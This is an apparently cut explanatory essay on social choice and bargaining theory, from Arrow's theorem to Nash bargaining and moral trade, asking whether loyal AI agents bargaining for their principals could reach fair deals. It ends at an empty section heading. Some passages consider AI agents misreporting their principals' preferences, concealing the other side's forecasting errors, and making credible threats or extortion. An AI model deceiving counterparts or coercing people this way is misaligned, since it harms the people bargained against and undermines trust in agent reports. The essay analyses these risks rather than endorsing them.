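Even if loyal agents knew exactly what each of their principals would want on reflection, the principals might still want different things. A deal could then come close to what the whole group wants only if the group wants something definite. The obvious way to find out whether it does is to combine everyone's preferences by a fair rule. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and many of its best-known results are proofs that no rule can meet a certain set of reasonable-sounding conditions.

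### A vote that goes in circles

Ines and Paul now share their flat with Mei, and the three of them have to decide what to do with the spare room.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | gym | office | guest room |
| Paul | office | guest room | gym |
| Mei | guest room | gym | office |

They vote on two options at a time. The gym beats the office, because Ines and Mei prefer it. The office beats the guest room, because Ines and Paul prefer it. But the guest room beats the gym, because Paul and Mei prefer it. If the group's preferences worked like one person's, the gym would have beaten the guest room. Whatever they choose, two of the three prefer the same alternative.

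The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If the gym faces the office first and the winner then faces the guest room, the guest room wins. If the office and the guest room go first, the gym wins. Agents negotiating under majority rule might never finish, because two of them could always do better by abandoning the current plan.

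The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory* reports that if every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of people and options grew. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is much more general. He considered every possible rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group. He then asked which rules meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out formally. In plain words, they are:

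1. The rule works for any combination of rankings people might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If Mei goes off the guest room, that can't affect whether the group prefers the gym to the office.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.

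Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. Majority voting meets all but the second.

The spare-room example contains most of the proof. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions and gives Ines and Paul their way whenever they agree. They both prefer the office to the guest room, so the group does too. Only Ines prefers the gym to the guest room. If the group shares that preference, she has got her way against both of the others. If not, the group ranks the guest room at least as high as the gym. Since it ranks the office above the guest room, it must also rank the office above the gym. Only Paul wants that, so he has got his way against both of the others.

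If that person is Paul, his power over that one choice gives him power over all the others. Suppose the options also include a library and a cinema, and everyone prefers the library to the office and the gym to the cinema. By the third condition, the group shares both preferences. It also ranks the office above the gym, because Paul does and he wins on that pair. The group's order is therefore library, office, gym, cinema, so it prefers the library to the cinema even if Ines and Mei prefer the cinema. By the fourth condition, only people's rankings of the library and the cinema matter to this result, so Paul gets the library over the cinema whenever he prefers it. The same argument works for any pair of options, which makes Paul a dictator. In a larger population, the proof starts with everyone and keeps splitting the winning group in two until one person is left.

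### Agents that vote strategically

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but a loyal agent could submit a false one. Suppose a rule accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner, and allows each of at least three options to win under some rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that, unless such a rule makes one person a dictator, somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

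The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example using the Borda count, in which a voter's first choice out of four gets 4 points, the second gets 3, and so on. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 and A wins. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied to the complaint that voters could manipulate his scheme this way by saying he intended it for honest people.

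The other two voters can use the same tactic by moving A to the bottom. If all three do it, A falls to 6 points and C rises to 9, tying with B. C could then win a tie-break, even though every voter prefers both A and B to it.

Human voters often lack the information to misreport their preferences well. They would need to know how others will vote and then find the best false ranking, which under some rules is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. AI agents would weaken this protection. An agent needs to solve only the cases it meets, not the hardest possible ones, and it may have dealt with the same neighbours hundreds of times, which would help it predict their votes. An agent that puts its principal first should also misreport whenever that helps the principal, unless the principal or some rule forbids it.

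Some strategic voting is fairly harmless. Supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election did prefer Gore to George W. Bush and were accepting a compromise. Strategic voting becomes a problem when agents invent preferences their principals don't have.

Replacing the vote with a negotiation doesn't solve this. Gibbard's proof covers any procedure in which people's moves determine a single outcome, including bargaining. If people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship gives everyone a best move that doesn't depend on what the others do. Agents would therefore gain from predicting one another's moves, and a deal could reflect whose agent predicted best as well as what the principals value.

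### Private choices

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a little personal freedom can conflict with Arrow's third condition, that the group should respect unanimous preferences. Of Arrow's conditions, this one seems the hardest to object to.

Sen imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Suppose each man gets to decide whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the group should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the group should rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the group's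 preferences go in a circle, as they did with the spare room.

If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Loyal agents could negotiate a contract that both men prefer, under which Prude reads it and Lewd promises not to. Each would give up control over his own reading because of his opinions about the other's. If bargaining cost almost nothing, such contracts could become common.

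It is less clear whether an idealized group would approve of them. Some philosophers would protect personal freedom by ignoring meddlesome preferences about other people's private affairs, and reflection might remove many of those preferences. Others think Sen described rights badly. If a person's right to choose what he reads includes the right to trade that choice away, the contract respects both men's rights.

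### Shared reasons

Part of the hope for reflective values is that people would think about why they want things, and the group would act on the best reasons. But when a group of perfectly logical people combines their views one question at a time, the group's resulting views can be inconsistent. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Suppose the housemates are deciding whether to buy meat from a certain farm.

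| | The animals there suffer | If they suffer, we shouldn't buy the meat | We shouldn't buy the meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Paul | no | yes | no |
| Mei | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a boycott and rejects the boycott. If the flat voted on the reasons and followed them to their conclusion, it would get the opposite result from voting on the boycott directly. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all people equally and treats all statements in the same way.

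This matters for bargaining because agents usually bargain over what to do. They would find one person in favour of a boycott and two against, so a boycott would be hard to negotiate. An idealized group that discussed the reasons first might conclude that it should stop buying the meat.

The group can always avoid inconsistency by accepting only what every member accepts, but here it would then accept none of the three statements. The later version of CEV handles disagreement in much the same way. The group can also apply this rule to preferences, ranking one option above another only when every member does. Its collective preference is then well defined, but has large gaps if people disagree about much.

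### Options on a line

Arrow required a rule to work for any rankings, but in some problems people's rankings follow a pattern. Preferences are single-peaked if you can put all the options on one line so that each person likes them less as you move away from that person's favourite in either direction.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears have to share one pot of porridge. Papa Bear likes it as hot as possible and Mama Bear as cold as possible. Baby Bear likes it warm, but prefers hot to cold. Warm beats hot by two votes to one, with Mama and Baby in favour, and beats cold by the same margin, with Papa and Baby in favour. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other,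 then beats every other option.

The options for the spare room can't be arranged on such a line. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no ordering of the options makes the preferences in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. One of the three options has to be in the middle, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but in the flat each option is somebody's last choice.

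When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median also removes the incentive to lie. Suppose three people want the heating at 17, 20 and 23 degrees. The person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the median stays at 20, and asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder. A loyal agent could therefore do no better than to report its principal's real favourite.

The bears only have to agree that temperature is what matters. They still like different porridge, so they don't agree in values. Some researchers think that discussion can produce this kind of agreement, and experiments with deliberating groups offer some support. But a choice about the long-term future involves many issues at once, and it is hard to see how a single line could represent them all. The median rule also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. An option that 51 people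 slightly prefer would win even if it ruined the lives of the other 49.

### How much people care

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Sen proved that asking people for numbers instead of rankings isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

Suppose Ines gives the gym 10 and the office 6. Her utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit, so 1,000 and 0 would describe the same preferences. If the group's choice between the two may depend only on the numbers for those options, the group can learn from hers only that she prefers the gym. To use more than her ranking, it needs a way to compare the strength of her preference with Paul's, or information from outside this pair of options.

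People could instead grade the options as "excellent", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the group could rank options by their median grades. This method meets Arrow's other conditions, adapted to grades, and in 2012 Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover it. But everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If Paul calls a merely dull meal "terrible", his grades may contain no more usable information than his ranking.

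If we can compare people's welfare, many rules for combining their preferences become possible. Suppose one future gives Ines 10 and Paul 2, and another gives Ines 5 and Paul 4. A rule that adds up welfare favors the first future, 12 to 9, while a rule that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person favors the second, 4 to 2. Both rules satisfy the comparable-welfare versions of Arrow's conditions. So even if we knew everyone's reflective values completely, we would still need a moral judgment about how to combine them into a unique collective value.

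### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. Suppose each person judges gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the group judges gambles in the same way and agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, including when they are all indifferent. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

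W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on.

A coin toss shows where the sum comes from. Option X gives Ines a utility of 1 and Paul 0, option Y gives Ines 0 and Paul 1, and option Z gives each of them 0.5. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives both an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the group must be too. The group's utility for Z is therefore halfway between its utilities for X and Y. The same reasoning for other gambles shows that the group's utility follows a straight line between any such options, which makes it a weighted sum of Ines's and Paul's utilities.

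Someone who cares about equality might prefer Z because it treats the two people alike, while the toss leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out preferring Z for that reason.

Even if we accept the assumptions, the theorem doesn't tell us what the weights are. This is easy to miss, because setting all the weights to 1 looks neutral. Suppose Ines and Paul put these numbers on three rules for the kitchen:

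| | Ines | Paul | Sum | Sum with Paul's numbers doubled | Sum with Ines's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meat | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Meat at weekends | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| Meat any day | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Meat at weekends has the highest total when the numbers are simply added. But as with Ann and Ben's holiday, rescaling changes the winner. Doubling Paul's numbers makes meat any day win, and doubling Ines's instead makes a meat-free kitchen win.

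### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to fix the scale is to give everyone's best option 1 and their worst option 0. But then someone who is happy with cheap food counts the same as someone satisfied only by caviar, and it isn't obvious that this is fair. Another is to scale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean across all the options. This gives enormous influence to people who are extremely picky.

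Suppose there are K options, and Bruno gives one of them a utility of 1 and the others 0. The variance of his utilities is (K − 1)/K². Scaling the variance to 1 widens the gap between his favourite and the other options to K/√(K − 1), which is about √K. A more typical person might give half the options 1 and the other half 0. The variance of that person's utilities is 1/4 before scaling, so the gap becomes 2.

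With 100 options, Bruno's gap is just over 10, so he can outvote five typical people who all consider his favourite bad. With a million options, he can outvote about 500 people, and with more than about 3 × 10²⁰, he can outvote eight billion. There are far more possible futures than that, so if the agents were bargaining over the whole future, Bruno would get what he wanted, however horrible everyone else found it.

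Few people are like Bruno, but a loyal agent could pretend that its principal is. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the options. Splitting a bad future into a thousand slightly different versions raises the weight of anyone who wants just one thing. Equal variance isn't a neutral way to weigh people's values when the list of options could include everything that might ever happen, though it may be a useful convention for a short, fixed list.

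### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's sum also assumes that people agree about the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch studied what happens when they don't. He considered two parties, such as two countries or a couple with a household robot, who build one machine to act for both of them. He looked for efficient policies, meaning those where no change would help one party without hurting the other.

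Critch found that an efficient machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. Whenever the machine observes something, it must also multiply the weight it gives each party by the probability that party had given to the observation.

For example, suppose Ines and Paul will divide €100 tomorrow, and each wants as much money as possible on average. Ines thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, and Paul thinks there is a 10% chance. They could agree that Ines gets everything if it rains and Paul gets everything if it stays dry. Each then expects €90 on average, so both prefer this deal to an even split, which gives each €50. If they start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Ines and 0.5 × 0.1 for Paul, a ratio of nine to one in her favour.

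We can't pick out this deal using fixed weights. With equal weights, every way of dividing the money adds up to €100, so an even split scores the same as the bet. With unequal weights, the person with more weight gets everything regardless of the weather.

These shifts can become very large. If Ines gave each of 20 independent events a 60% chance, Paul gave each a 40% chance, and all 20 happened, her weight relative to his would grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The machine would then serve her values almost exclusively because she had predicted better, even though that is no evidence that her values were better.

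Both parties agreed to this in advance, but their agreement may not mean much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Respecting their unanimous wish looks much less attractive once we know they can't both be right. CEV, by contrast, is based on what people would want if they knew more, and a better-informed Paul would never have taken the bet about the rain.

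Critch assumes that the parties' final beliefs are common knowledge and that they still disagree. Aumann's theorem rules this out for people who share a prior. When people have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights work again. Agents could therefore come closer to the ideal by sharing information before making a deal. But a loyal agent that spots a mistake in the other side's forecast may earn more for its principal by betting on the mistake than by pointing it out.

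### Does Arrow's theorem rule out the hope?

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings, so it doesn't prove that no system could find a fair compromise between everyone's values, although people sometimes cite it that way. Bargaining agents can use much more than rankings, including how strongly each person wants something. If Mei badly needs the guest room because her father is ill, her agent can offer the others something valuable in return. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallback positions, uses strengths of preference without comparing them between people. It does this by measuring every option against the fallback, which breaks Arrow's fourth condition.

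A deal also doesn't require a group ranking. The housemates need only one arrangement that all three prefer to having no deal, such as giving each use of the room four months a year. The cycle arose because any two of them could overrule the third. If every change needs everyone's consent, the cycle stops, since Ines would block a switch from the gym to the guest room. The drawback is that much then depends on what happens if they don't reach a deal.

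If reflection gave everyone the same values, Arrow's theorem would not be an obstacle, because the group's ranking would be the one everyone shared. If people's reflective values still differed, the theorem could matter more to the hope that a deal will match an ideal. Even then, there is only one actual set of reflective values to combine, and the theorem doesn't rule out ranking the options for that one case. It applies if people have to choose a general rule before they know what those values are, as they probably would, and if they insist on using only rankings.

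The choice of weights is a more serious obstacle than Arrow's theorem. Critch shows that when the parties can randomize between policies, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. In the kitchen example, no meat, weekend meat and daily meat were each the best choice under some set of weights. So any efficient deal, even one that gives one side nearly everything, will match some version of the collective ideal. To test whether bargaining had found the right version, someone would first have to justify a set of weights without looking at the deal.

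## Bargaining theory: how fallback positions, power and threats shape the deal

Each bargaining agent only has to compare an offer with its principal's fallback position, so nobody has to justify a set of weights. Game theorists use bargaining theory to try to predict which deal the agents will reach. Its simplest models assume that each side knows the other's preferences, which makes bargaining easier than it would be in practice.

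### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) considered two people who could both gain from any of several possible deals. He assumed that they were highly rational, had equal bargaining skill and knew each other's tastes completely. Two copies of one AI model, working for different people, might fit this description better than any two humans.

Nash proposed four conditions for the deal such people would reach, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out in modern form:

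1. No other deal is better for one person without being worse for the other.
2. If the two people's situations are exactly alike, they gain equally.
3. Rescaling one person's utility numbers doesn't change the deal.
4. If the two would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it after someone crossed other deals off the list.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Write u for what a deal is worth to someone and d for what their fallback position is worth. Among the deals that leave nobody below their fallback, the rule picks the one with the largest value of

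(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

To see why, we can rescale both people's utilities so that each fallback is worth 0 and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each person. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small enough chance of that deal, and otherwise the deal worth 1 to each person, would have a product above the maximum of 1. We can then add imaginary deals to make the list of deals symmetrical without letting any total exceed 2. On this longer list, the first two conditions require the deal that gives each person 1. By the fourth condition, removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the choice.

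In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap goods. If Bill gives his book, whip and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4, a product of 56. Bill also has a ball, worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. Adding the ball changes the gains to 12 and 5 and raises the product to 60, so Nash's solution includes it.

Kıbrıs points out that people read such rules either as predictions of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator about what they ought to do. Nash meant his rule as a prediction. A deal would match an ideal only if the agents reached it and an idealized group would recommend it.

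### Ways to get 70 out of 100

Ann and Ben can earn €100 by running a market stall together, but they must agree how to split it. Each values every euro equally, so we can measure their utilities in euros. If neither can earn anything without the other, both fallbacks are 0 and the product of their gains is largest when they take €50 each.

Then someone offers Ann €40 to work elsewhere that day. Her fallback rises to €40. The product is now largest when she gets €70 and Ben gets €30, which leaves each of them €30 better off than without the deal.

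Suppose instead that nobody offers Ann a job, but she credibly threatens to wreck €40 worth of Ben's equipment if he doesn't agree to her terms. His fallback falls to −40, and she gets €70 again. For any pair of fallbacks that leaves room for a deal, her share is

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

where d₁ is her fallback and d₂ is Ben's. She gains 50 cents for every euro she adds to her own fallback, and 50 cents for every euro she can take away from his.

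| | Ann's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternatives | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ann has a job offer | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Ann threatens Ben | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| Ann's threat would cost her €10 to carry out | −10 | −40 | 65 | 35 |
| Both make a €40 threat | −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |

The total is €100 in every row, so a group that added up utilities would have no reason to prefer any of these splits. Ann's and Ben's preferences also stay the same from row to row. The €20 moves because of power, and reflection on their values would not explain it. An idealized group might decide that the job offer entitles Ann to more, but it would be odd to decide that the threat does. Nash's rule treats the two alike because it uses only the utilities and the fallbacks, regardless of how each side got its fallback.

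Need can also weaken a bargainer. Suppose Ben is poor, so that his first few euros matter much more to him than later ones, and his utility is the square root of the money he gets. With both fallbacks at 0, Nash's rule now gives Ann €67 and Ben €33. Kıbrıs reports that under this rule, people do better when their opponent becomes more averse to risk. Ben would rather take a small sure sum than risk losing the deal, so he ends up with less. His position is much like that of the farmer in Krier's example who cheaply sells the right to pollute.

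Economists also use a version of Nash's rule for people with unequal bargaining power. It applies an exponent to each person's gain before multiplying the gains together. If the exponents are 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben, Ann gets €70 even though both fallbacks are 0. A better AI model might give its principal a similar advantage, though only trials can show how large it would be.

### Other rules, and the value of patience

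Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, criticized Nash's fourth condition and replaced it. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. Suppose Ann and Ben could each gain at most 100 points of utility, and the deal with the largest product of their gains gives them 75 each. An invention then makes better deals possible, so that whatever Ann gets, Ben could have at least as much as before. One of the new deals gives Ann 100 and Ben 70. Nash's rule picks it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so Ben loses 5 points although his opportunities have improved. If the other new deals lie on a straight line between that one and a deal giving Ann 0 and Ben 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 77.

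This rule also gives poor Ben a little more, €38 of the €100 instead of €33. But the split still depends on the fallbacks, and when Ann has her job offer, she again gets €70.

Neither rule describes the talks themselves. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, treated them as a series of alternating offers. Ann proposes a split, and Ben either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and so on until someone accepts. Waiting is costly, because a euro in the next round is worth only δ₁ euros now to Ann and δ₂ to Ben, where both numbers are less than 1. Ann should offer Ben just enough that he gains nothing by waiting to make his own proposal, which in turn would offer her just enough to accept. Solving these two requirements together gives Ann a share of

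(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both numbers are 0.9, Ann gets €53, because going first gives her a small advantage. If she is more patient and her number is 0.95, she gets €69. Making offers faster shrinks the advantage of going first but not the advantage of patience. If these two people's agents traded offers almost instantly, Ann would still get about €67. People with savings can usually wait longer than people whose rent is due soon.

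Rubinstein also considered a version in which each round costs a fixed amount, and its results are even more lopsided. If a round costs Ann €1 and Ben €2, and Ann makes the first offer, she gets the whole €100. If a round costs her €2 and him €1, she gets €1.

Ann and Ben agree immediately in these examples, but *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) showed that even fully informed, rational people may not. Busch and Wen changed the model so that what each side receives before a deal depends on how both act during the talks, as it might in a strike. If both sides are patient enough, some outcomes involve delay and waste. So agents that bargain easily and know each other's preferences could still fail to reach the efficient deals that Krier hopes for.

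### Making a threat credible

In 1950 Nash took the fallbacks as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the theory to threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no deal, and the two then bargain with those choices as their fallbacks.

Suppose Ann would have to pay a €10 fine for wrecking Ben's equipment. Her threat to do so still raises her share to €65 if Ben believes it. In this example, a threat raises Ann's share whenever carrying it out would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. But if the talks failed, she would have no reason to carry out the threat, since she would pay €10 and get nothing. Ben may therefore ignore it.

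Ben's agent could rule out a bluff if it could inspect the threatening agent and see that it was built to carry out its threats whatever the consequences. The openness about goals that Aguirre and colleagues recommend would therefore also help a threatening agent prove that it wasn't bluffing.

Threats may also be easier to sustain between parties who deal with each other often. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), a theoretical study of two-person bargaining, found that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. Neighbours' agents would meet repeatedly and could sign contracts.

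Ben could protect himself by getting a threat of his own, which would bring the split back to 50–50. Suppose a threat costs €5. If both pay, they each end up with €45, but if only Ann pays, she ends up with €65 and Ben with €30. Each therefore has a reason to pay, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If both had threats and the talks broke down by accident, they would lose €40 each, whereas without threats they would have lost nothing.

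### Compromise between people who disagree

Bargaining over values can be more hopeful than Ann and Ben's case, where every euro one of them gets is a euro the other doesn't, because people who disagree about values often care most about different things.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and a friend who gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. He thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small change in his diet, and she roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents at a modest cost. Neither has changed the other's mind about morality. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

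Such a deal can work even between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about the facts, such as when each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then believes that the two donations together do as much good as $500 to their own cause. They should still make the deal if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

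The gains could be much larger if people were bargaining over the long-term future. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to control the first human-level AI: deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove mainly the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal needs, and keep some of every species. Tomasik thinks this might give each side a guaranteed 60.

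In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call an outcome that serves two moral views at once a "hybrid good". For example, some people might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, but both could accept a society of people who are very blissful and very wise. Suppose the two sides have 100 planets to divide, and each gets one point for a planet devoted entirely to what it values. An even split gives each side 50 points. If each side valued a mixed planet, which serves both views, 90% as much as a dedicated one, making every planet mixed would give each side 90 points. Mixed planets beat an even split as long as each side values them more than half as much as dedicated ones.

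Sometimes the two sides want different regions of space. If most people wanted an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way and a minority wanted to maximize total happiness across the universe, the minority could have all the other galaxies. Both groups might consider the result close to the best possible future. A minority could also trade for changes that the majority would barely notice, such as better treatment of digital minds.

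These are the best examples of how bargaining might work well without agreement in values. If most people's reflective values were this compatible, loyal agents could give nearly everyone most of what they would want on reflection.

### When there is little to trade

Moral trade is rare now, and Ord thinks the main practical reason is a lack of trust. If Victoria's friend agrees to become a vegetarian as part of a trade, she has to trust that he isn't secretly eating bacon and that he wasn't about to give up meat anyway. AI agents could check receipts, but they would find it much harder to verify what someone would have done without the deal. Rebecca could exploit this by announcing a $1,000 donation to the gun lobby that she never intended to make. Her offer to trade would then work like a threat, because she would be using the announcement to get Christopher to redirect his own donation.

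Voters made moral trades in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, when thousands of people offered on websites to swap votes with people in other states. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader, and in return a Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Gore. A later site was meant to cancel out donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats, but it closed before it made any trades, probably because of legal questions.

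Better contracts wouldn't help people whose values leave them nothing to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources, so that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. If one side wants all matter to become the best kind of bliss, and the other wants it to become the best kind of wisdom, a mixture may be nearly worthless to both. Suppose each side would get 100 points if every planet were dedicated to its own goal, and a mixed planet is only 10% as good as a dedicated one. Mixing every planet would give each side 10 points, while dividing the planets equally and leaving each other alone would give each side 50.

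Similar values can make this worse. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Some people would prefer a fight to an even split. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the matter in reach, M, they could make a brain worth M². A 50% chance of winning all the matter is therefore worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

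The timing of the deal could also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that today many people might get most of what they want from a few goods they badly need. Once they are enormously rich, they may want further resources without limit, which would make them much harder to satisfy under the same bargaining rule.

Even a good moral trade reflects power. Tomasik says that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". He draws the best available compromises between the ecologists and the welfarists as a curve, on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 if the welfarists get w. If the two sides are equally likely to win the race, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the split is near 34 and 88. Both results are efficient, and both sides prefer them to a fight. But if the ecologists' better odds came from owning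 more computers, those odds are no evidence of how much an idealized group would care about wild animals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats a serious danger to this approach. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Whether or not the animal lover pays, the world is worse by their values than if the person making the threat had never existed.

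Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage if making bad things takes fewer resources or is more effective than making good ones. Suppose 2% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and on some moral view each unit used this way does 30 times as much harm as a unit of ordinary use does good. Out of a possible 100 points of value, the other 98% of resources would produce 98 and the threats would subtract 60, leaving 38. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might lose most of their resources to extortion, since they are probably less willing to threaten others. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth.

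### Two attempts at repair

The person who proposed one AI per person in 2010 suggested a simple defence against threats. Each AI's utility would have a lower limit equal to the value of the fallback, which in that scheme is the random draw. The AI would then regard any worse outcome as no worse than the fallback, so threatening to make things worse would gain nothing.

This works in the market stall example. If Ben's agent counts a loss of €40 as 0, Ann's threat no longer affects the deal and they split the money evenly. The limit wouldn't affect her job offer, which would still get her €70. It also couldn't improve a fallback that was already terrible, as the random draw can be.

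It is less clear that an agent with such a limit is still loyal. It would not spend even €1 to save Ben from a real loss of €40. If offered a coin toss that would either win Ben €110 or lose him €40, it would value the toss at €55 on average, though the true figure is €35. It would therefore turn down a certain €50 for Ben to take the toss.

Ben might still choose this agent before the bargaining starts. Without the limit he gets €30. With it, he gets €50 if Ann gives up her threat, but loses €40 if she carries it out anyway. If the chance that she does so is q, he comes out ahead on average when

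50(1 − q) − 40q > 30,

which means when q is less than about 22%. In that case the limit serves Ben's interests as a policy, even though on a bad day the agent will stand by while he gets hurt. Whether this is loyalty depends on whether an agent should serve the person who chose the policy or the person who is now losing his equipment. Limiting the change to threats, so that the agent still protected Ben from accidents, would help. But the agent would then have to tell a threat from a hard bargain, and the line between them isn't clear.

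The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested bargaining in two rounds. The first starts from a fallback in which everyone dies, on the assumption that this happens if people fail to build a safe AI together. In this round, each person's utility function treats everyone else's life as already going the way that person would most like. Somebody who wants their enemies to suffer therefore has no reason to bargain for it, and the agents mainly settle what each person's own life will be like. The outcome becomes the fallback for the second round, in which people's full preferences count. Somebody can now bargain for their enemies to suffer, but the enemies can refuse and keep what they got in the first round.

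This is a cleverer fix, because it changes the fallback itself and limits what people can gain from hostile wishes. But the first round ignores kind wishes as well as cruel ones. A father's agent would bargain as though his daughter already had the life he wants for her, and could ask for that life only in the second round.

One critic pointed out that somebody might want their experiences to include a detailed simulation of an enemy in pain, which makes it hard to separate one life from another. Kosoy hoped further theory could solve this but wasn't certain. A person who sincerely preferred extinction to any world with suffering would also reject every deal, so Kosoy considered filtering such people out or ignoring more of their preferences. Somebody would then have to decide, before any bargaining, which values disqualify a person from an equal say.

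Kosoy's scheme looks promising for its purpose, which was to guarantee each person an acceptable life, perhaps in a private utopia. Kosoy didn't expect it to produce the best possible future.

### Why principals would distort their agents' goals

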